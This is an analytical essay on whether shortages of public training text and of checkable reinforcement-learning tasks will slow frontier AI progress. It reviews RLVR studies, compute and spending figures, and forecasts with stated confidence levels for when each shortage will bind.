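Contest problems, textbooks and public code are the sources of tasks that overlap most with human-written text. Barber and Denain mention tasks based on textbook questions, and *BioAlchemy* (2026) turns biology papers into training tasks. Commercial software overlaps less, because a manual doesn't show what a program does with every input. The software's owner can supply that missing information. Benchling, for example, has a partnership with Anthropic on biology workflows, and Barber and Denain think such partners probably help to make environments or tasks.

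Experts' unpublished knowledge overlaps least. DePue writes that experts already supply a large fraction of hard tasks and that much useful knowledge exists only inside organisations or in people's heads.

Human-written text and automatically checkable tasks both draw on human knowledge, but new tasks don't have to come from public text. A developer that has used every web page can still pay a tax accountant to write a new task. The accountant could instead spend those hours writing explanations for pretraining, so pretraining and training on tasks may compete for experts' time.

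### Using the same page twice

A page used as text can still be used as a task. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the words of a textbook exercise and its solution. The developer can later hide the solution, ask the model to work it out, and check the final answer.

Even pages without exercises can serve both purposes, as *Golden Goose* showed by removing steps from ordinary text. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, split web text into sentences and had a model reason about what a missing sentence would say. Another model judged whether the prediction meant the same as the original. This training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a test of difficult science questions from 31.3% to 39.4%, and its score on a mathematics contest from 20.6% to 27.2%.

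The text included Wikipedia, which was probably already in the model's pretraining data. But Li and colleagues mainly compared their model with the version before this training, not with one trained again on the same pages in the usual way. They also added selected questions and answers for mathematics. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) points out that raw text has no objective check, so such methods reward agreement with the original text and give no reward for a sensible sentence that differs from it.

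A page loses its value as a task if the model remembers the answer, because every rollout then passes. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the questions in the MATH-500 test when given only the first 60% of each. In a similar check, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that the model scored 58% on MATH-500 but zero on a newer contest. Changing the numbers can make a remembered calculation useful again, but it doesn't help if the model has memorised the main idea of a proof.

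### How tasks can replace text

Reinforcement learning can partly replace written solutions, because the grader needs only the final answer and the model writes the working itself. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) started reinforcement learning at different points in the pretraining of a model with 1 billion parameters. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%, excluding runs that failed to improve. After 10 billion tokens, it gave a better score than training on one written solution per problem.

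The advantage held only when written solutions were scarce. With about 23 solutions per problem, imitation alone was more likely than reinforcement learning to get at least one right answer in 8 or 32 attempts.

*Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026) found a similar pattern when training models to search a network of linked facts. Models trained to imitate successful searches scored 79.1% with 2,700 questions and 86.3% with 8,700. Reinforcement learning then added 7.8 points with the smaller set but only 2.4 with the larger one. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning on 2,700 questions therefore reached 86.9%, slightly more than imitation alone on 8,700.

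Both experiments concern demonstrations for a particular skill. Evidence that tasks can replace general pretraining text is less direct and comes mainly from the sustained pace of frontier AI progress in 2025. Forethought believes progress would still have been faster with more internet text.

### Why tasks also depend on text

Because a task teaches a model little until the model sometimes succeeds at it, gaps in the pretraining text can make well-designed tasks useless.

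In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) demonstrated this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu taught three small models each operation separately, then tested them on problems that combined two to four steps. None of the models solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts, and two of them still scored zero after reinforcement learning. The third had occasionally solved a training problem (6 out of 2,000), and reinforcement learning raised its score to 47.6%.

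After seeing just 100 combined problems with solutions, one of the models that had stayed at zero scored 6.4%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.2%. With 300 examples, the model scored 75.1% before reinforcement learning and 98.8% after it.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much pretraining text a model needs before reinforcement learning can teach it to solve harder problems. They presented arithmetic problems as stories and varied how often one kind of story appeared in pretraining, where it was used only for very simple problems. If that kind made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning couldn't teach the model to solve harder problems presented as the same kind of story. At 1%, it worked even for problems with 20 steps.

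The experiment used models with only 100 million parameters, and it's unclear how the 1% figure applies to frontier models. One per cent of the 10 billion pretraining tokens is 100 million, or about a thousand books. If larger models need the same amount of text, most professions have enough. If they need the same share, a 30-trillion-token run would require 300 billion tokens, which few specialist subjects could supply.

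Adding relevant text to pretraining can also increase the gain from tasks that already improve a model. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised scores on harder mathematics problems substantially more when pretraining included an additional 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text. Making the model four times larger raised its scores before and after reinforcement learning but did not increase the gain between them.

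### The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. If it only does the latter, tasks can't replace text that would have taught a new ability. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, which gives a pass@256 of 92%. Training then raises the pass rate on one problem to 50% and lowers it to zero on the other. The average pass rate rises from 1% to 25%, but the average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%, because the model can now solve only one of the two problems.

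Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Manual checks suggested that lucky guesses didn't explain the results.

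Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model limits what current RLVR can achieve, though they suggested that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might change this. They found that imitating a stronger model did extend a model's abilities, but a frontier developer has no stronger model to imitate.

ProRL, a training method from 2025, is evidence for the opposing view. According to *Golden Goose*, it mixes several kinds of reasoning task and changes the algorithm so that training can run for more steps. Zhang and colleagues cite its success on generated tasks that the original models did badly on. Pretraining covers ordinary mathematics and code much more thoroughly than these tasks, which leaves less for reinforcement learning to add.

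Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation. On problems of 2 to 10 steps, which pretraining had covered, reinforcement learning improved the model's success rate on single attempts but not its pass@128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 points.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why pass@256 can fall even while a model learns something new. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the estimated pass rate is 12.5% and pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it can reduce the variety of the model's answers. In the paper's experiment, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the problems raised the single-attempt score only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256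 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times did become solvable. That alone is weak evidence of a new ability, since a model with a 0.1% pass rate has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Chen and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight rollouts. This raised pass@256 above the original model's level on difficult tests. (Their method directly discourages wrong answers, so it can learn even when every rollout fails.)

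Bansal and colleagues blame the loss of variety on imitation training before reinforcement learning. When they skipped imitation, both the single-attempt score and pass@32 rose. But imitation training can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' results, because their mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few for the original model to catch up with the trained one.

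Studies of models' internals also have mixed results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's output probabilities but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that were linked to reasoning and appeared only during training. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things.

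The evidence best fits a view between the two extremes, in which a model can learn more from tasks than it did from text, but this learning still depends on skills it got from text. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can combine steps a model already knows into solutions it didn't previously produce. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) adds that learning hard problems can extend a model's abilities but may make it forget how to solve easier ones. Most of this evidence comes from small models, and much longer training of frontier models could give different results.

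### How tasks produce new text

Reinforcement learning can also add to the supply of text. Barber and Denain report that developers reuse successful rollouts as examples in the middle stage of training. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a larger version of this. A team turned more than 84% of the code changes it collected into about 220,000 tasks, had small and medium-sized open models attempt them, and kept 1.1 million rollouts totaling more than 100 billion tokens.

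That is about 450,000 tokens per task, far more than a typical code change contains. The rollouts can also include information that the repository lacks, such as the error message a failed fix produces. Including material from other sources, the team had 134 billion tokens of this kind, less than 0.5% of a 30-trillion-token pretraining run. Such text is therefore more useful for teaching models to work with software than for increasing the total amount of training text.

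Better models can also produce better tasks. In *WebFactory* (2026), a strong agent attempts automatically generated tasks on websites without needing human raters. A more capable agent should complete more of these tasks, producing more examples for the next model.

The same process can spread mistakes, because bad work that a grader accepts may end up in the next model's training text. The process also favours subjects in which models already succeed, because those produce the most usable rollouts.

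### Accounting compared with software engineering

DePue believes that models would be as good at accounting as at software engineering if developers had equally good text and tasks for both. He gives no data for this, but the two shortages could plausibly compound.

A public code repository supplies both text and tasks, because it often contains finished code, a record of how that code changed, and tests. A company publishes its accounts but keeps the invoices, ledgers and emails behind them private, and no test suite can confirm that an accountant classified every lease correctly.

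The table uses invented numbers to compare what a developer might get for the same budget.

| | Software engineering | Accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the developer can afford | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Share with a working grader | 90% | 60% |
| Share of those that the model sometimes solves | 40% | 10% |
| Useful tasks | 3,600 | 150 |

Accounting ends up with 24 times fewer useful tasks than software. Higher costs account for a factor of 4, unreliable graders for 1.5, and weaker pretraining for another 4. If each useful task produced five good rollouts, the next model would have 18,000 new examples in software and 750 in accounting.

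Buying more tasks may be an expensive way to close the gap. At the same success rate, raising the number of useful accounting tasks from 150 to 600 would take another 7,500 tasks, or $7.5 million at $1,000 each. If 1,000 recorded examples of accountants' work, also at $1,000 each, raised the share of tasks the model sometimes solves from 10% to 40%, the developer would get the same 600 useful tasks for $1 million. Qu's results suggest that examples can have such a large effect, but only on very simple problems.

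A model that is weak at accounting can still learn from basic accounting tasks, so the two shortages are likely to make each other worse mostly in advanced work.

### The human-quality ceiling

Even if developers could hire enough experts, the quality of human-made data would still be limited. Forethought calls this limit the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best data that developers can easily get from experts or from things experts have built. Filtering web text moves average quality towards this ceiling. So does paying former investment bankers to build financial models, as OpenAI has reportedly done, or having models copy complex software through replication training.

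All these methods extract quality that already exists. To exceed that quality, AI systems would have to produce better data themselves. For example, a model could think for a long time about a problem, and the developer could then train the next model to reach the same result more quickly.

Tasks can provide data above the human level more easily than text can. Forethought notes that setting a hard problem and checking the solution is easier than solving it, so environments built by people already produce some data above that level. For example, a grader that measures how fast a program runs can reward code that is faster than anything a person has written. But a grader that compares each attempt with an expert's answer may reject work that is better than the expert's.

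New inventions could also leave AI systems short of text and tasks at the same time. Models learned about the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, from millions of posts and codebases. No such material would exist for a technique newly invented by an AI system, and existing training environments might teach outdated methods. Forethought expects AI developers to overcome this with better learning methods and synthetic data, but expects this to take extra resources.

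### Whether progress could still accelerate

Forethought argues that the ceiling would slow AI progress without stopping it from accelerating. Constructing data may make each improvement take 50% longer, but if that percentage stays the same at every stage, each improvement can still take less time than the one before.

The arithmetic is right if the handicap multiplies every step by the same amount. Let the first step take T months, let each later step take r times as long as the previous one, and let the handicap be h. The steps then take:

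hT, hrT, hr²T, …

The ratio between one step and the next is still r for any value of h. The table shows this for a 12-month first step and r = 0.8, along with two other kinds of handicap. All values are in months.

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 | 14.4 | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| Every step takes 6 months longer | 18 | 15.6 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
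| 50% longer at first, with h growing by 30% per step | 18 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 20.2 |

With a fixed six-month delay, progress still accelerates, but no step can take less than six months. Such a delay could arise if every new model needed data from slow laboratory experiments. In general, progress accelerates only if h grows by a factor of less than 1/r per step, which is 1.25 in this example, so progress slows down if h grows by 30% per step.

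Forethought's conclusion could therefore still hold if the handicap changes, but not if it grows too fast. The handicap could grow if better work becomes harder to check, or shrink if better models can construct data more cheaply.

The argument also depends on the assumption that steps would have become shorter without the handicap. Forecasts of this kind extrapolate past software progress, and Forethought acknowledges that much of that progress may have come from better data. If improvements become harder to find once AI systems can no longer extract that data from people, r could be higher than past progress suggests. But data in many areas is already close to the human-quality ceiling, and Forethought points out that if software progress there hasn't slowed, the ceiling's effect is probably small.

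## How soon either shortage could slow frontier training

A data shortage is binding when another dollar spent on data would improve a model more than another dollar spent on compute:

gain from extra data ÷ its cost > gain from extra compute ÷ its cost

The *Golden Goose* experiment nearly tested this directly. For the same chip time, adding new tasks raised the smaller model's mathematics score about 4.3 times as much as more practice on the old ones did. So the shortage was binding if the new tasks cost less than 3.3 times as much as the chip time. Large developers can run this test on their own models but rarely publish the results, so outsiders must rely on indirect signs.

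### Why a shortage can bind before the data runs out

The Chinchilla formula shows how the effects of a text shortage would build up. Suppose a developer has trained a model at the best ratio of tokens to parameters, and both exponents in the formula are 0.35. Half of the avoidable error (everything above E) then comes from the model's limited size and half from the limited text. Without more text, a larger model reduces only the half that comes from size. The table shows how much more compute the developer would then need to get the same improvement.

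| Increase in compute with enough text | Increase needed if the text stays the same |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.1 times |
| 4 times | 5 times |
| 16 times | 66 times |
| 53 times or more | No amount is enough |

The text shortage has almost no effect at first, then quickly becomes severe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by about 30 governments, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a 53-fold increase takes two and a half years. Developers that train small models on a lot of text have more time before the shortage slows them, because limited text causes less than half of their models' avoidable error.

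A text shortage can limit a developer before it has used all the text in the world, because the remaining text may be poor, private or too expensive. The shortage doesn't limit a developer that has used all its text but lacks the compute to train on any more.

### Prices and budgets

If data is scarce, its price should rise, and developers should spend a growing share of their budgets on it. Price trends are hard to judge because public reports don't compare tasks of the same difficulty over time. A task may cost more because it is harder to make, even if such tasks are no scarcer than before.

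Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, estimated in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that training on one hard software task uses $10 to $1,000 of compute. He argued that a developer could reasonably spend a similar amount on obtaining the task. The prices of $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain heard a few months later overlap with his range, so they don't clearly indicate scarcity.

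If Mercor is typical of data companies, data's share of spending roughly halved between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Mercor's revenue grew 1.7 times over that period. Anthropic's compute bill grew 3.8 times, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth in compute spending at about 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI.

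Mercor may not be typical, since newer rivals could have taken some of its business and developers also make data themselves. The share could also fall during a shortage, because developers can't spend more on good tasks if vendors can't produce enough of them.

### Compute that moved to another stage

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had used much more than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to better returns from post-training, which follows pretraining and now consists largely of reinforcement learning.

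Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, the pretraining cost of a model fell from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still cost $2 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that the company lacked the time, the compute for experiments, or enough good post-training data, and that competition made it unwilling to wait. A shortage of tasks may therefore have been one of several limits on GPT-5, even if there was no shortage of text.

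Two other accounts also suggest that GPT-4.5's results can be explained without a text shortage. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a post on the tmychow blog, used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how much benchmark scores should improve with more pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this trend predicted for a tenfold increase in compute over GPT-4. If OpenAI had been badly short of text, GPT-4.5 should have fallen below the trend.

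Developers can't keep shifting compute to post-training at the early pace. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, so gains from reinforcement learning could slow even if developers had unlimited tasks.

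Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but said the forecast could be wrong because good text and environments are in limited supply. An independent estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute would therefore be a useful test of the forecast.

### Busy chips and small final runs

Chips appear to be scarce, whereas a severe data shortage might leave developers with more chips than they could use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens from AI models was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. The figures are very uncertain, and Epoch AI later found that capacity for the long inputs typical of AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the chipmaker TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion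 in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more.

Busy chips are weak evidence about training data, however, because a developer with no useful data left could use its spare chips to serve waiting customers. Anthropic's figures are more informative. Anthropic states in its filing that "customer demand exceeds available compute", yet Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use rose from about half of its compute spending to at least two thirds. Anthropic evidently still expects more research and training to be worth turning some customers away. But that spending can include compute used to generate data, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has enough data.

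Only a small part of research spending goes to the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give these estimates:

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
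| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. OpenAI could in principle have spent several times as much on its final runs without buying more chips. It may have lacked the data to make larger runs worthwhile, or learned more from experiments, but the totals don't show which.

These are shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. A shortage of data also affects experiments less than final runs. Forethought points out that researchers can use the same data in every experiment, so much of a developer's research could continue even if its supply of new data stopped growing.

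### Progress where data is thin

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, has risen by a nearly constant 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. We would expect a steady rise if there were no shortage of text or tasks, but it could also happen if developers offset a shortage by spending more and improving their methods.

An overall index is also a poor way to detect shortages in particular fields. Benchmarks favour mathematics, code and other subjects with clear answers, for which training tasks are easiest to make. A model could improve quickly in these subjects but slowly at tax planning, and the slow progress would hardly affect the index.

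Models perform worse where there is less text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture correctly but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. It also notes that most evidence for reasoning methods comes from mathematics and programming, so it is unclear how well these methods work in fields such as law.

This evidence shows that models know less in some areas, but not that they are improving more slowly there. Ethiopian scores could be rising just as fast from a lower starting point. To show that scarce data slows progress, researchers would need to compare the same fields over several generations of models. Commercial choices could also explain differences between fields, because developers have put far more work into coding than into many other jobs.

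### Forecasts and their assumptions

The forecasts mostly concern different outcomes. DePue predicts how fast AI will automate the economy, while Greenblatt asks whether better environments will produce a sudden jump in ability. Forethought separates three phases: automating AI research, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, and wide use of AI across the economy.

| Forecast | Role of data | Main assumption |
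|---|---|---|
| DePue | It sets the speed at which AI automates the economy | Today's methods are nearly good enough but will keep needing a lot of data |
| Forethought, automating AI research | Shortages might cause a significant delay | Skills from reinforcement learning may not transfer well between tasks |
| Forethought, software-driven acceleration | It would be surprising if shortages more than doubled the time needed | Progress comes from needing less compute and data |
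| Forethought, wide deployment | AI learns most work in competitive industries within about a year | AI learns as efficiently as people, and companies provide their data |
| Greenblatt | Better environments help sustain the existing trend | The trend already includes many improvements of this kind |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No hard limit before 2030, and uncertainty afterwards | Training compute grows about 125-fold |

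DePue and Forethought disagree mainly about how much data a model needs to learn a job. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people could record their work for four months, which would provide about 300 years of experience, or roughly 80,000 working days. The objection Forethought is answering rests on the premise that today's methods need millions of examples of each job. If they do, 80,000 days is far too few, though it would be more than enough for a system that learns as efficiently as a person.

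DePue also argues that the last missing data can be especially valuable. If a model completes each step of a 20-step job correctly 99% of the time, it finishes the job without an error only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Data that raised accuracy on each step to 99.9% would raise the completion rate to 98%, so a company might pay a lot for a seemingly small improvement.

Forethought's deployment forecast also depends on companies agreeing to share their records, but AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought expects AI companies to get the records anyway, either by paying a lot for them or by agreeing that a model trained on a company's data will work only for that company. These models would protect each company's advantage, but AI would learn more slowly because nobody could combine data from different companies.

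Forethought's forecast of a software-driven acceleration has a further weakness. Some improvements to training methods work better with more compute and data, and Forethought accepts that a shortage of compute could therefore prevent the acceleration. It doesn't count this as a data limit. But larger training runs usually also need more data, so the two limits may be hard to separate.

Greenblatt was responding to the idea that developers had used poor environments so far and that good ones would soon bring a leap in performance. He thought better environments had probably already driven much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. He also thought steady trends come from many separate advances, each of which looks exceptional to the people working on it. He considered a breakthrough possible but unlikely.

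He extended the trend from 2025 and expected models to complete half of well-defined, month-long tasks by about 2028. If the length of task they could complete doubled every six months, they would reach week-long tasks in about 2027. The report that GPT-6 Astra can already complete such tasks suggests progress is ahead of that schedule, but it doesn't show whether better environments are the reason.

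The authors also have different interests. DePue calls data companies a good investment without saying whether he owns shares in any. Forethought's author has previously forecast a software-driven acceleration, and acknowledges that those forecasts would be too aggressive if improving data became much harder. Greenblatt has no obvious commercial interest in the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is not a commercial document, but a report that needs support from many experts and governments is likely to leave a wide range of outcomes open. It treats outcomes from stalled to accelerating progress as plausible by 2030.

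### Data compared with chips, power and money

In its 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030. It expected power to be the first limit, followed by the capacity to make chips.

Under the Chinchilla rule, such a run would need about 820 trillion tokens, or 2.7 times the effective stock of 300 trillion. A developer could instead use all 300 trillion and train a model 2.7 times larger than the rule recommends. If both exponents are 0.35, the model's avoidable error would be only 6% higher than with enough text. This would match a run with enough text and 71% of the compute, a setback of less than three months if compute grows fivefold a year.

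This supports Epoch AI's view that other limits would come first, but the calculation is optimistic in two ways. The model would have about 110 trillion parameters, which would make it very expensive to run. The 300 trillion figure also counts repeated text as new, although repetition harms larger models more. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out images, video and private text.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits in energy, chips or data. Under the Chinchilla rule, the text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a developer that now uses 30 trillion tokens would need about 11 times as many, or 335 trillion, which is close to the effective stock. The report also says that compute would grow about 3,000-fold by 2030 if the recent trend continued. That would require more than 1,600 trillion tokens,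 over five times the effective stock.

A later Epoch AI report, *AI in 2030*, argues that existing trends in data, investment, hardware and energy can continue until 2030. It names investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most credible reasons for a change. Data isn't on that list. (Epoch AI has its own connection to a developer, since OpenAI commissioned many of the FrontierMath questions.)

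More recent figures suggest that chip supply will constrain the leading developers within a few years. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and that the size of the largest data centre doubles every seven months. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so for now their compute can grow faster than the world total if they take a larger share.

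That can't last indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grows about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If the three companies together start with 25% of the total and these rates continue, they would need all of it in almost five years, or in about three if the total grew 2.5-fold a year instead. Their growth would have to slow before then, because other companies also need chips.

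Money could limit frontier training sooner than either shortage. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was running at about $46 billion a year. Revenue was growing quickly, but a long slowdown would make it hard to pay for larger training runs.

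Data costs much less than compute. The $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly considered spending on environments is about 1% of the annual cost of those five compute deals. If money were the only obstacle, Anthropic could buy ten times as many environments by giving up about a tenth of that compute. The harder problem is finding enough experts and checking that their tasks work.

### When each shortage is likely to matter

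As of late 2026, a shortage of public text probably already limits the largest developers slightly (about 65% confidence). Forethought believes that limited text has reduced the gains from larger pretraining runs, and the growing use of synthetic text suggests that developers want more text than they can easily collect. Disclosed datasets have stopped growing, which fits this view, although a lack of compute could also explain it.

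Stanford's AI Index repeats a forecast that public text will run out between 2026 and 2032, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*. That forecast doesn't cover when the shortage would start to waste a large share of training compute. By the calculation above, the shortage would waste half the compute in a training run of about 5 × 10²⁹ operations. Such a run is more than twice the size Epoch AI thought possible by 2030, so a text shortage probably won't waste this much compute before then (about 75% confidence). This seems more likely to happen in the early 2030s if compute keeps growing and developers find no better substitute.

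A shortage of mathematics and coding tasks probably (about 70%) won't be the main limit on progress in those fields before the end of 2028. Developers have already used many of the easy sources, but proof checkers and existing software can help them produce hard tasks with reliable graders. Models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 in a little over a year, even though people in the industry were already complaining about task quality. The compute needed for very long rollouts may become a problem first. Confidence is lower for later years because no public experiment has shown that generated tasks can keep improving the best general models.

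A shortage of data probably already limits progress in work that is hard to check, such as much of accounting, law and medicine (about 80% confidence). Developers lack access to private records and reliable graders, and more compute alone provides neither. The shortage will probably last until at least the end of 2029 (about 60% confidence). This estimate is less certain because a method that learned from a few hundred examples could quickly remove much of the problem. Forethought expects automated AI researchers to find such a method, but a similar shortage could delay their development because AI research also involves judgement that is hard to grade, particularly in choosing which questions to pursue.
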